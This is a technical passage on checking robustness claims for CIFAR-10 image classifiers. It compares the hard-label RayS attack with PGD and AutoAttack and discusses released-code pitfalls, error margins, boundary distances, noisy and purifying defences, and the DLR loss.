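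PGD needs to be run with both the cross-entropy and margin losses because neither is stronger on every model. Croce and Hein ran PGD on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. With their most reliable settings, the models' average accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.42% under the margin loss. The margin loss was therefore stronger on average, but cross-entropy was stronger on Mądry's model.

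Running several attacks on the same loss is a poor substitute for this check. On the ballot images, Mahmood and colleagues found that PGD, Auto-PGD and PGD with momentum all failed when they used the cross-entropy loss.

Chen and Gu ran PGD for 100 steps of size 0.007. According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, and ten random starting points are usually enough. They suggest testing for convergence by doubling the number of steps. If PGD then breaks more images, it had not converged, and part of any gap between PGD and RayS comes from stopping too early.

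The evaluator also has to be consistent about images that the model gets wrong without any attack. Robust accuracy counts them as failures, but attack success rates usually leave them out. SENSE classified 91.9% of Chen and Gu's images correctly before the attack and 42.5% under RayS, so RayS succeeded on about 54% of the images that the model had got right. Subtracting that success rate from 100% would give a robust accuracy of 46% rather than 42.5%.

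### Running the released code

Chen and Gu released a script for attacking robust models. Some of its defaults and quirks can spoil the check:

- The default limit is ε = 0.05 and the default budget is 10,000 queries. At 0.05, RayS counts adversarial examples that a claim at 0.031 doesn't cover, so a sound model could look falsely robust.
- The attack expects pixel values from 0 to 1 and clips them to that range, but many networks take inputs from −1 to 1. The code can convert the images inside the model if the user supplies the mean and standard deviation. If the user instead feeds in images that already run from −1 to 1, a change of 0.031 is worth only half as much, and the clipping turns the darker half of the range into mid-grey.
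- A mistake in the last condition of the script makes it exit with an "Invalid dataset" message for every model but one, including the model in Chen and Gu's own sample command. Changing the last two "if" conditions for the model name to "elif" fixes this.
- The option that limits the number of images takes the first ones in the test set, not a random sample.
- The script discards the adversarial images and keeps only the distances, query counts and success flags. The evaluator has to save the images to verify them.

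To verify each saved image, the evaluator checks that the model misclassifies it, that no pixel value has changed by more than ε, and that every pixel value lies in the valid range. The evaluator should store the images as floating-point numbers because RayS returns images only just across the decision boundary, often by about 0.00002 per pixel value. Saving them in an 8-bit format can shift each value by up to 0.002, which may push an image back into the correct class.

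Tiny numerical differences between two runs of the network can have the same effect. If an image fools the model on the first run but not the second, the evaluator can move it slightly further in the same direction, as long as ε allows it, and query the model again.

### Why only one direction of the gap is informative

Suppose that the evaluator tests n images. Let b be the number that only the hard-label attack broke, and c the number that only the white-box attack broke. Then

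$$A_{\text{white}}-A_{\text{hard}}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad A_{\text{true}}\le A_{\text{white}}-\frac{b}{n}.$$

The equation holds because images that both attacks broke, or that neither broke, cancel out. The inequality holds because the evaluator now has adversarial examples for b images that the white-box figure counts as robust.

A good white-box attack uses more information than RayS, so it should give a slightly lower accuracy. If RayS gives the lower accuracy instead (b > c), the white-box figure is too high by at least b − c, regardless of why PGD failed.

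If the model's accuracy is higher under RayS than under the white-box attack, the comparison doesn't show whether the model is falsely robust. The white-box attack may have found nearly all the adversarial examples, or both attacks may have missed many. On a model called MMA, for instance, accuracy under RayS was half a percentage point higher than the reported figure, which was almost six points too high.

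The totals can also hide a failure that the image-by-image comparison would reveal. These two invented cases give the same accuracies, 51.5% under PGD and 54.0% under RayS:

| Images out of 1,000 | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Broken by both attacks | 460 | 400 |
| Broken only by PGD | 25 | 85 |
| Broken only by RayS | 0 | 60 |
| Broken by neither | 515 | 455 |

In case 1, RayS doesn't lower the robust accuracy estimated with PGD. In case 2, PGD missed adversarial examples for 60 images, so the true robust accuracy is at most 45.5%.

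Croce and Hein measured a case where two attacks broke different images. On a 2020 CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues, Croce and Hein's strongest gradient attack reduced accuracy to 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Combining all four attacks in AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Square Attack was by far the strongest of the four, but it failed on some images that a weaker attack broke, amounting to nearly 2% of the test set.

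PGD is an imperfect white-box attack, so b will rarely be exactly zero. Carlini and colleagues expect "very few instances" in which a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient-based one fails. They recommend checking whether those images have something in common and why the white-box attack missed them.

An evaluator who needs just b can save time by running RayS only on the images that survived PGD. For a model with 50% accuracy under PGD, this halves the work.

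### How many images

Chen and Gu recommend 1,000 images for a quick check. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy A measured on n random images is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}},$$

which is 3.1 percentage points for an accuracy of 45% on 1,000 images and 1.0 point on 10,000. Feature Scattering shows how a sample can differ from the full test set. It classified 91.3% of Chen and Gu's 1,000 images correctly without an attack, but Croce and Hein (2020), in *AutoAttack*, give 89.98% for all 10,000.

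If two attacks ran on different samples of 1,000 images, the margin for the difference between their accuracies would be about 4.4 points. Using the same images makes it smaller, because an unusually easy sample raises both accuracies. The margin then depends mainly on the number of images on which the attacks disagree:

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

With b = 30 and c = 5 on 1,000 images, the gap is 2.5 points and the margin of error is 1.1 points. The evaluator could be confident that RayS also beats PGD on the rest of the test set. If each attack had been run on a separate sample, the same gap would be well within the margin of error.

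These margins matter only for conclusions about images outside the sample. On the images tested, each verified success proves that PGD missed an adversarial example. A sample of 1,000 is therefore enough to detect a large overestimate, but a corrected figure for publication should be based on the full test set.

### How many queries

Chen and Gu allowed RayS 40,000 queries per image on robust models and report that its results stayed stable after about 10,000 iterations. If they counted iterations as their released code does, each iteration is a fast check, plus a binary search if the flip passes that check, so 10,000 iterations use somewhat more than 10,000 queries.

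The structure of the search also suggests a rough minimum budget. A full pass takes 6,655 fast checks, so a budget of 10,000 leaves enough for about 300 binary searches. The search won't complete the first pass on an image that needs more. A budget of 40,000 leaves room for up to ten further passes over the single pixel values.

At 40,000 queries per image, a check on 1,000 images runs the network 40 million times. A 100-step PGD attack on the same images computes 100,000 gradients for each loss. RayS uses much of its query budget on images it has already broken, because it keeps searching for a closer boundary. Chen and Gu's version for single images can stop at the first adversarial example within ε, which is enough to measure robust accuracy.

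Too small a query budget can make RayS miss a problem, but it can't cause a false alarm. If 5,000 queries are enough to show that RayS beats PGD on many images, the evaluator can stop. If RayS does worse than PGD, the evaluator should check that the model's accuracy under RayS has stopped falling, for instance by doubling the budget. Carlini and colleagues say that gradient-free attacks sometimes need more than 100,000 queries.

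Xu and colleagues report that their newer ray search uses queries more efficiently than 13 other methods. Before switching to it, an evaluator should confirm that it is at least as strong as RayS under the L-infinity limit.

### The comparison on five models

In 2020, Chen and Gu compared PGD with SignHunter and Square Attack, and also ran hard-label attacks on the same five networks and 1,000 random test images. The standard adversarially trained network is their retrained version of Mądry's. The table shows accuracy without an attack, under 100-step PGD with each loss, and under two hard-label attacks.

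| Model | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | RayS | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.4% | 50.6% | 51.5% | 54.0% | 76.8% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.3% | 55.3% | 57.3% | 71.6% |
| SENSE | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.9% | 42.5% | 66.6% |
| Feature Scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 54.8% | 44.5% | 70.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.0% | 75.3% | 68.9% | 46.9% | 70.5% |

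On standard adversarial training and TRADES, RayS left accuracy 3.4 and 2.0 points higher than the stronger PGD attack did, as expected from an attack that uses only predicted labels. On SENSE, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation, it left accuracy 15.4, 10.3 and 22.0 points lower. PGD with the margin loss therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 154, 103 and 220 of the 1,000 images. These are minimum counts because Chen and Gu published only totals, and PGD probably broke some images that RayS didn't.

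The gaps are far larger than the margin of error. For SENSE, if PGD broke 20 images that RayS did not, and RayS broke 174 that PGD did not, the margin of error would be 2.6 points, compared with a gap of 15.4 points.

RayS also changes the ranking. Adversarial Interpolation, Feature Scattering and SENSE are the three most robust models under PGD with cross-entropy but the three least robust under RayS, where TRADES comes first.

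Feature Scattering shows why the evaluator should run PGD with both cross-entropy and margin losses before turning to RayS. Switching PGD from cross-entropy to the margin loss closes 15.6 points of its 25.9-point gap with RayS. An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have correctly suspected that the model was falsely robust, but would have blamed the gradients for a gap that came largely from the choice of loss.

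HopSkipJump left accuracies 14 to 26 points higher than RayS on these models. It still left Adversarial Interpolation with 70.5% accuracy, below the 75.3% under PGD with cross-entropy, and it beat PGD on Feature Scattering by 0.4 points, or four images. Chen and Gu conclude that any hard-label attack might expose falsely robust models, but that inefficiency limits HopSkipJump. PGD with the margin loss did better than HopSkipJump on all five models, so someone who used HopSkipJump instead of RayS in the six steps would have seen nothing unusual in the totals. Sign-OPT was even weaker and is useless for this check, since it left every model with at least 84% accuracy.

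### Average decision boundary distance

RayS records how far each image had to move before the prediction changed. Chen and Gu call the mean of these distances the average decision boundary distance, or ADBD:

$$\mathrm{ADBD}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\hat x_i-x_i\|_\infty ,$$

where x̂ is the closest misclassified image that the attack found. The mean covers all the test images, whether or not the distance is within ε. An image that the model already gets wrong counts as almost zero.

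Many papers instead report the average distortion of only the successful adversarial examples. This average can't exceed ε, and for attacks like PGD it is nearly always close to ε, so it reveals little about the model. It can even change in the wrong direction. Suppose four images have boundaries at distances of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, and ε = 0.031.

| Boundary distances | Robust accuracy | Average distortion | ADBD |
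|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 50% | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 0.01, 0.032, 0.05, 0.07 | 75% | 0.010 | 0.0405 |
| 0.01, 0.03, 0.10, 0.14 | 50% | 0.020 | 0.070 |

In the second row, one boundary has moved just outside the limit. Robust accuracy rises by 25 points, but the average distortion halves, which makes the model look weaker. ADBD hardly changes. In the third row, two boundaries have moved much further away, and only ADBD reflects the improvement. ADBD therefore helps distinguish a model that is robust well beyond ε from one whose boundaries lie just outside it.

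On the five models, the ADBD under RayS was 0.038 for standard adversarial training, 0.040 for TRADES, 0.029 for SENSE, 0.030 for Feature Scattering and 0.031 for Adversarial Interpolation. The last three had reported much higher robust accuracies than the first two, but their decision boundaries are closer to the images on average. They have the highest clean accuracy, so their averages include fewer misclassified images, which have distances of almost zero. The difference would therefore be larger among correctly classified images alone.

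A weak attack inflates ADBD. For the network with standard adversarial training, HopSkipJump gave 0.060 and Sign-OPT gave 0.202. That network even scored higher than TRADES (0.196) under Sign-OPT, but lower under RayS and HopSkipJump. ADBD values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same attack with the same budget. Chen and Gu point out that cutting the budget can also make ADBD inaccurate.

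Failed searches can distort the mean too. If RayS never finds a wrong class for an image, the released code uses the distance to an all-white image, which can be as large as 1. One such image among 1,000 can add 0.001 to the ADBD, which is noticeable when models differ by 0.002. The median distance, which Carlini and colleagues suggest as an alternative to the mean, would hardly change.

The individual distances are more useful than their average. Sorting them gives the accuracy under RayS at every ε from a single run, because the accuracy at any ε is the share of images with a larger distance. This shows whether a model loses its advantage just beyond 8/255. PGD doesn't give these distances directly, but Carlini and colleagues note that a binary search over ε for each image produces them. An evaluator could then compare the two attacks' distances and see that RayS finds closer boundaries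 even on images that both attacks broke.

The distances also show which images are most vulnerable. Jung and Szyller argue that evaluations should look for such worst cases as well as averages. They chose 1% of the training images, all close to a decision boundary, replaced their labels with the runner-up class, and trained a network by Mądry's method. Among the images whose wrong label the network had learned, changes within 8/255 restored the original label 91.10% of the time. An attack aimed at a chosen wrong class succeeded on only 36.82% of ordinary images. The higher figure shows that a small group of images can be far more vulnerable than the average suggests. It doesn't measure the risk to normal test images, because the mislabelled images are artificial and restoring a true label is probably easier than causing an error.

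### Sixteen published models and the case of MART

Chen and Gu later extended the comparison to 16 CIFAR-10 models and published the results with their code. Most of the reported figures come from the papers that introduced the models. An asterisk marks models trained with extra data.

| Model | Reported | RayS | Difference | ADBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAR* | 59.8% | 63.2% | +3.4 | 0.0480 |
| RST* | 62.5% | 64.6% | +2.1 | 0.0465 |
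| HYDRA* | 57.2% | 62.1% | +4.9 | 0.0450 |
| MART* | 65.0% | 62.2% | −2.8 | 0.0439 |
| UAT++* | 56.3% | 62.1% | +5.8 | 0.0426 |
| Pretraining* | 57.4% | 60.1% | +2.7 | 0.0419 |
| Robust-overfitting | 58.0% | 58.6% | +0.6 | 0.0404 |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 57.3% | +0.9 | 0.0403 |
| Backward Smoothing | 54.9% | 55.1% | +0.2 | 0.0403 |
| Adversarial training (retrained) | 50.6% | 54.0% | +3.4 | 0.0377 |
| MMA | 47.2% | 47.7% | +0.5 | 0.0345 |
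| Adversarial training (original) | 47.0% | 50.7% | +3.7 | 0.0344 |
| Fast adversarial training | 46.1% | 50.1% | +4.0 | 0.0334 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 68.7% | 46.9% | −21.8 | 0.0305 |
| Feature Scattering | 60.6% | 44.5% | −16.1 | 0.0301 |
| SENSE | 57.2% | 43.9% | −13.3 | 0.0288 |

Chen and Gu write that they used all 10,000 test images, but this is doubtful for the five models from their earlier experiment. Those models have the same clean accuracies as on the earlier sample of 1,000, and all but SENSE have the same RayS results. The clean accuracies for TRADES, SENSE, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation also differ from the full-test-set figures that Croce and Hein list. The gaps for the last three are much too large for the sample size to matter.

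On 12 of the 16 models, accuracy under RayS was higher than the reported accuracy, by 0.2 to 5.8 points (2.7 on average). Chen and Gu say this usual pattern can occur on truly robust models because a hard-label attack has less information. The reported figures came from different attacks, so the size of the gap also depends on how thorough each original evaluation was.

MART is the borderline case. Its accuracy under RayS was 62.2%, 2.8 points below the reported 65.0%. Wang, Zou and colleagues released three MART networks with *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020). The table lists the WideResNet-28-10, which they trained with an additional 500,000 unlabelled images. Ma and colleagues measured 51.50% for MART under their stronger attack, but probably on a different network.

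If the reading rule is taken literally, MART's reported figure is at least 2.8 points too high. But the evidence is weaker than for SENSE, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation. If RayS had run on only 1,000 images, its margin of error would be 3.0 points, enough to explain the difference. MART's clean accuracy in the table matches the full-test-set figure, so Chen and Gu probably used all 10,000 images, which would reduce the margin to about one point. The reported figure could still come from a different set of images or a slightly different limit. An evaluator with the network could settle this by running PGD and RayS on the same images.

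Croce and Hein list MART at 56.29% under AutoAttack, so the reported figure was almost nine points too high, about three times the gap RayS had indicated. MART is still more robust than TRADES, which they list at 53.08%.

The MART result also helps in judging other small differences. Seven of the 16 models have the same clean accuracy and the same reported robust accuracy in both lists, and their measured robust accuracy was five to seven points higher under RayS than under AutoAttack. A reported figure about equal to the RayS result is therefore probably several points too high, though the reading rule doesn't prove it.

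## Where the hard-label check misses or misleads

A hard-label check can raise a false alarm about a sound model or miss a falsely robust one. A verified adversarial example proves that the model fails on that input, so false alarms come only from mistakes in running the attack or counting its successes.

### Errors that fake a success

Rounding can push an image just over the limit. CIFAR-10 images use whole brightness levels, and a limit of 0.031 allows a change of 7.905 levels. If the evaluator saves an adversarial image in an 8-bit format, any change above 7.5 levels rounds to 8, which exceeds the limit. The same image would pass under a limit of 8/255.

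Clipping causes a much larger error if the images run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, because it moves every black pixel by half the full range. Chen and Gu define success by the search radius, so an implementation that checks only the radius could accept such an image. The evaluator should instead measure the change in the exact numbers that enter the model.

A wrong mean or standard deviation in the input normalisation can also make the network less accurate. If only the hard-label run has this fault, the drop in accuracy looks like evidence that the model is falsely robust. The two runs should therefore give the same clean accuracy before either attack starts.

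An evaluator can find a false gap between two attacks by measuring accuracy over all images for one and only over the images classified correctly before the attack for the other. Under PGD with the margin loss, TRADES classified 55.3% of all images correctly, which is 64.8% of those it got right before the attack. An evaluator who compared 64.8% with the model's 57.3% under RayS, which is a share of all images, would wrongly conclude that RayS had beaten PGD by 7.5 points.

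A model whose answers vary between calls can also give a wrong label by chance, and RayS makes thousands of queries and keeps the favourable answers. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are wrong at random, wherever the image lies. The fast check then passes 1% of useless directions. If the first query of the binary search that follows is also wrong, which happens 1% of the time, the recorded distance is halved. With 6,655 fast checks in a full pass over a CIFAR-10 image, both errors would occur in succession at least once for nearly half of all images. An image whose boundary lies at 0.05 could then count as broken at 0.025. Querying the returned image many more times exposes the error.

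### Why RayS misses adversarial examples

RayS changes every pixel value by the same amount, apart from clipping, so it can miss adversarial examples that need unequal changes. Suppose a model's input has two pixel values, and the model makes an error when δ₁ − 3|δ₂| exceeds 0.02, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes to those values. Increasing only the first value by 0.03 causes an error. But if both values change by r, δ₁ − 3|δ₂| is at most −2r, so RayS finds no boundary at any distance.

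Even among sign directions, the search can stop at a local optimum or run out of queries. Liu and colleagues identify the number of dimensions and errors in choosing blocks as the main bottlenecks. Their bound adds up the errors from all 12 stages for a CIFAR-10 image and all 18 for an ImageNet photograph, so a poor choice among the large blocks can still weaken the final direction.

RayS can also skip a boundary when a ray leaves the correct class and re-enters it before the radius that the fast check tests. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe a fine-grained search that increases the radius in small steps until the label changes. With steps of 0.001, this search takes 31 queries per direction to reach 0.031, or about 206,000 for a full pass over a CIFAR-10 image. Scanning only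 the final direction of each image that survives RayS takes far fewer queries and would catch some of the skipped boundaries, though not those along directions that RayS had already discarded.

### The miss on MMA

MMA, the max-margin training method, shows how these weaknesses can hide an overestimate of robustness. The table combines Chen and Gu's RayS result with Croce and Hein's measurements on CIFAR-10. The rescaled margin loss is a margin loss that doesn't depend on the size of the logits.

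| Evaluation of MMA | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reported | 47.18% |
| RayS | 47.7% |
| Square Attack | 55.53% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 50.12% |
| Auto-PGD, rescaled margin loss, any wrong class | 50.26% |
| Auto-PGD, rescaled margin loss, each wrong class in turn | 41.74% |
| AutoAttack | 41.44% |

RayS did not flag the problem, although the reported figure was 5.7 points too high. The RayS result was 6.3 points above AutoAttack's, within the usual range of five to seven points. The check will normally miss an overestimate smaller than this gap. It also missed the overestimate for the Robust-overfitting model, which had a reported accuracy of 58.0%, against 58.6% under RayS and 53.42% under AutoAttack.

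Whether the check flags a model also depends on the white-box attack used for comparison. If an evaluator had tested MMA with Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, the measured robust accuracy would have been 50.12%, and the RayS result would have been 2.4 points lower. The reported figure came from a better evaluation, so there was less overestimation for RayS to reveal.

Aiming at each wrong class separately was the most effective change, lowering MMA's accuracy by 8.5 points and that of Mądry's model by 1.8. After MMA training, the wrong classes are about equally distant, so an untargeted attack may have trouble settling on one. RayS could have the same problem, because it accepts any wrong class. Running a targeted hard-label attack such as GuidedRay against each wrong class would test this conjecture.

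### Models that answer at random

Random answers cause misses as well as false alarms. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) flipped a share of a classifier's answers on MNIST and measured how far HopSkipJump had to move the images, using the median L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixels.

| Answers flipped | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
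|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

If a model answers one query in twenty wrongly, it looks more than three times as robust to HopSkipJump. A single wrong answer during the binary search can leave the attack far from the boundary, and noise also makes its estimate of the boundary's orientation less accurate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues designed PopSkipJump for noisy models, so it estimates the noise around each point and adjusts the number of queries accordingly. They used it against dropout, random cropping and Gaussian input noise, and found that these defences added almost no robustness to the underlying network.

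Nguyen and colleagues explain why noise disrupts the fast check in RayS. Their defence adds random noise δ to the hidden features h of a network. Let L be the correct logit minus the largest wrong one, and let r be the best radius so far. Along a new direction d, the fast check measures approximately the sign of

$$\big(r-g(d)\big)\,\nabla_xL\cdot\frac{d}{\|d\|}+\nabla_hL\cdot\delta .$$

If the new direction is only slightly better, r − g(d) is small and the noise can determine the result. Late in the search, most remaining improvements are likely to be small.

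They also tested SignFlip, another hard-label attack for the L-infinity limit, on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-50 kept 20.5% accuracy without a defence, 82.5% with noise in its hidden features and 85.5% with noise in its input. Noise added little robustness against PopSkipJump, so much of this gain probably comes from weakening the attack. A hard-label check that didn't account for the noise would fail to flag these models as falsely robust.

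### What averaging costs

The simplest remedy is to repeat each query and take the majority answer. With three votes, a 5% error rate falls to about 0.7%, but 40,000 queries per image become 120,000. Three votes are far too few near the decision boundary. If the model misclassifies a point 55% of the time, it takes about 270 queries for the majority to show a misclassification with 95% probability, and at 51% it takes about 6,800.

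Repeating every query equally often is wasteful. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that HopSkipJump with majority voting needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump to reach the same distance. Much of the difference came from HopSkipJump sampling very close to the boundary, and sampling further away narrowed the gap considerably. PopSkipJump can still need a million queries at high noise levels, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested it only for the L2 distance.

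With a fixed query budget, averaging more answers per step leaves fewer steps for the search. Nguyen and colleagues measured this for SignHunter, a score-based attack, on a VGG-19 network with noisy features. With 1,000 queries, accuracy was 43.2% without averaging, 27.1% with five answers per step and 31.7% with ten. Ten answers per step worked better with 10,000 queries, reducing accuracy to 17.0%.

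An evaluator who controls the model can avoid most of this extra work by fixing the random seed, so that the model's outputs are repeatable. The resulting images may fool the model only under that seed, so the evaluator has to retest them with fresh randomness. Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model's average output is wrong. Moving the images further into the wrong class, within ε, makes them more likely to stay misclassified in the retest.

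### Defences that purify or round the input

Hard-label attacks work well against a deterministic defence that changes a model's scores but not its decisions. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine defences that run an optimisation each time they classify an image. One of them, by Alfarra and colleagues, adjusts the input to make the classifier more confident in the class it already predicts. This flattens the cross-entropy loss but leaves the decision boundary unchanged.

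Alfarra and colleagues reported 79.2% robust accuracy for a defended network on CIFAR-10. RayS with 10,000 queries reduced this to 66.6%, the same figure as for the network without the defence. Alfarra and colleagues also ran a hard-label attack, but it left 86.0% accuracy, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%. Croce and colleagues suspect that they used the attack incorrectly or stopped it too early. Adversarial examples made with Auto-PGD on the undefended network were more effective than RayS, leaving 63.7% accuracy.

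For the other eight defences, Croce and colleagues relied on gradient attacks, often adapted to the defence. Purification can also make a query attack very slow. One of the nine defences takes 518 times as long as the plain network to classify an image, so 10,000 queries to it take as long as 5.18 million queries to the plain network.

Rounding every pixel value to a whole brightness level before classifying creates a different difficulty. Along a sign direction, all the values then jump to the next level together, so within a limit of 8/255 the label can change at only eight distances. RayS can't distinguish two directions whose boundaries fall on the same step, so it may miss improvements that need several small gains. An evaluator can search on the model without the rounding, then round the images and verify them on the real model.

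Compression also discards detail, but in a more complicated way. Räber and colleagues tested a compressor with useless gradients. At 4/255, accuracy was 78.84% under white-box PGD but 48.76% under PGD that targeted only the classifier. These results don't show how well a hard-label search would handle the compressor.

### Defences against query attacks

Some defences interfere with queries near a decision boundary. *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) adds noise to the model's scores when its confidence is low, and hard-label attacks spend most of their queries on such inputs. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump did better against this defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than HopSkipJump did in a targeted attack on ImageNet. If the claim is about white-box robustness, the evaluator can switch off the noise during the search and then test the resulting images with it on.

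Other defences look for suspiciously similar queries and block the sender. They may protect an online service, but they don't change the network's decision boundary, and an evaluator with a private copy of the network can bypass them. Liu and colleagues report that one such defence, Blacklight, detected none of the queries from their attack, DPAttack.

### When to use another hard-label attack

RayS suits untargeted attacks under the L-infinity limit, and Xu and colleagues describe it as restricted to them. Because RayS spreads the change evenly, an L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 would let it change each pixel value by only 0.009. HopSkipJump or a newer L2 attack is a better choice under an L2 limit, and so is PopSkipJump if the model is noisy. According to Ma, Xu and colleagues, earlier ray searches had not been more query-efficient than attacks that move along the boundary. GuidedRay is the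 natural replacement for testing a claim about one particular wrong class.

RayS can run out of queries on large images. A full pass over an ImageNet photograph takes about 413,000 fast checks, so a budget of 40,000 runs out before RayS has finished testing blocks of about five values. RayS still fooled undefended ImageNet networks on almost every image, but a robust network may require finer changes. RayS also starts from a poor direction. On a ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues measured an average distance to the boundary of 0.518 along RayS's starting direction, compared with 0.078 along DPAttack's. DPAttack is therefore a good option when queries are scarce, as is *ADBA*.

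### Do better gradient attacks make the check unnecessary?

The evidence supports much of the objection that PGD failed because evaluators used poor losses, and that a better loss makes RayS unnecessary. Targeted Auto-PGD finds more adversarial examples than RayS on SENSE, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation, and it exposed the overestimate on MMA that RayS missed. Chen and Gu themselves refer readers to AutoAttack for the best estimate of robust accuracy.

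Even a better loss is still a surrogate, and researchers often choose it after seeing how earlier ones failed. RayS needs no loss, gradient or step size, so a new training method can't defeat it merely by changing the scores. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge similarly argued in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that simple defences are less likely to stop attacks that use only the final decision. Nguyen and colleagues tested AAA, a defence that alters a model's scores to mislead score-based attacks without changing its predictions. Under SignFlip, a hard-label attack, the ResNet-50 kept 20.4% accuracy with AAA and 20.5% without it.

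RayS left Adversarial Interpolation with 46.9% accuracy, while FGSM left it with about 77%. This gap is evidence against another objection, suggested by Liu and colleagues' analysis, that RayS only approximates FGSM and so should add nothing to a white-box evaluation.

On an ordinary deterministic network, RayS usually breaks few of the images that survive the better gradient attack. If it breaks many, the gradient attack has a fault that may not show in its loss values. Croce and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for defences that adapt at test time, using both RayS and Square Attack to check whether the defended model is more robust than the underlying network.

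## Getting a better estimate after the alarm

When RayS breaks many images that PGD missed, PGD's estimate of robust accuracy is too high, and the evaluator needs a better one. RayS also gives only an upper bound, which was loose for SENSE, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation.

| Model | RayS | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| SENSE | 42.5% | 34.22% |
| Feature Scattering | 44.5% | 36.64% |
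| Adversarial Interpolation | 46.9% | 36.45% |

The two columns come from different tests. Chen and Gu ran RayS on 1,000 images at ε = 0.031, while Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on all 10,000 at 8/255. The smaller sample was slightly easier, since the three models' accuracy without an attack is 0.4 to 1.3 points higher on it. Neither this difference nor the margin of error of about three points explains gaps of 8 to 10 points.

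Subtracting a fixed correction from the RayS figure wouldn't work either, because the gap between RayS and AutoAttack varies. RayS left accuracy five to seven points higher than AutoAttack did on the seven published models that allow a direct comparison, and the gap was larger on these three.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It runs four attacks on every image:

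- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 steps
- Auto-PGD on a loss called targeted DLR, with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes
- FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes
- Square Attack, the score-based random search, with one run of 5,000 queries

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so all of them are targeted, but on ImageNet more than 900 are left out. All settings are fixed, so an evaluator can't weaken the test by choosing a poor step size.

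AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. On Adversarial Interpolation, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 37.54% and the combination reduced it to 36.45%, so the other three attacks broke 109 images that the best one missed.

Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to carry a pixel value across its whole permitted range. At certain checkpoints it may halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

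- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

At the first checkpoint, for example, the step size stays at 2ε only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. If the attack halves the step size at every checkpoint, the step size falls from 16 brightness levels to a sixteenth of a level.

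The checkpoints scale with the length of the run, so a longer run also explores longer with large steps. With 1,000 steps, the first checkpoint comes after step 220. Ordinary PGD with a fixed step size tends to stop improving after a few steps, even in a long run.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the margin loss. Most of the exceptions, including Adversarial Interpolation, were models on which PGD worked best with a constant step of 2ε. With cross-entropy and five restarts, Auto-PGD reduced Adversarial Interpolation's accuracy to 69.36%, while PGD with constant large steps reduced it to 62.52%. A better step-size rule is therefore not enough to correct the estimate for this kind of model.

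### The DLR loss

DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. If s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are the logits sorted from highest to lowest, the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=\frac{\mathrm{CW}(x,y)}{s_1-s_3}.$$

The numerator of the DLR loss is the margin loss, and the denominator is the difference between the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 5, 4 and 1, with the correct class first, the margin loss is −1 and the DLR loss is −0.25. Multiplying all the logits by 50 changes the margin loss to −50 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.25, because the numerator and denominator both grow by a factor of 50. The DLR loss also contains no exponentials, so high confidence can't make its gradient round to zero as it does with cross-entropy.

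For a correctly classified image, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0. Unlike cross-entropy, it distinguishes the two cat pictures. The loss is about −0.008 for version A, in which "dog" is almost as probable as "cat", and −1 for version B, in which all nine wrong classes are tied.

Differentiating the formula suggests another reason why the loss works well on models with imbalanced gradients, where the slope of the correct logit dominates the attack. For a correctly classified image,

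$$\nabla_x\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{(z_y-s_3)\,\nabla_x s_2-(z_y-s_2)\,\nabla_x s_3-(s_2-s_3)\,\nabla_x z_y}{(z_y-s_3)^2}.$$

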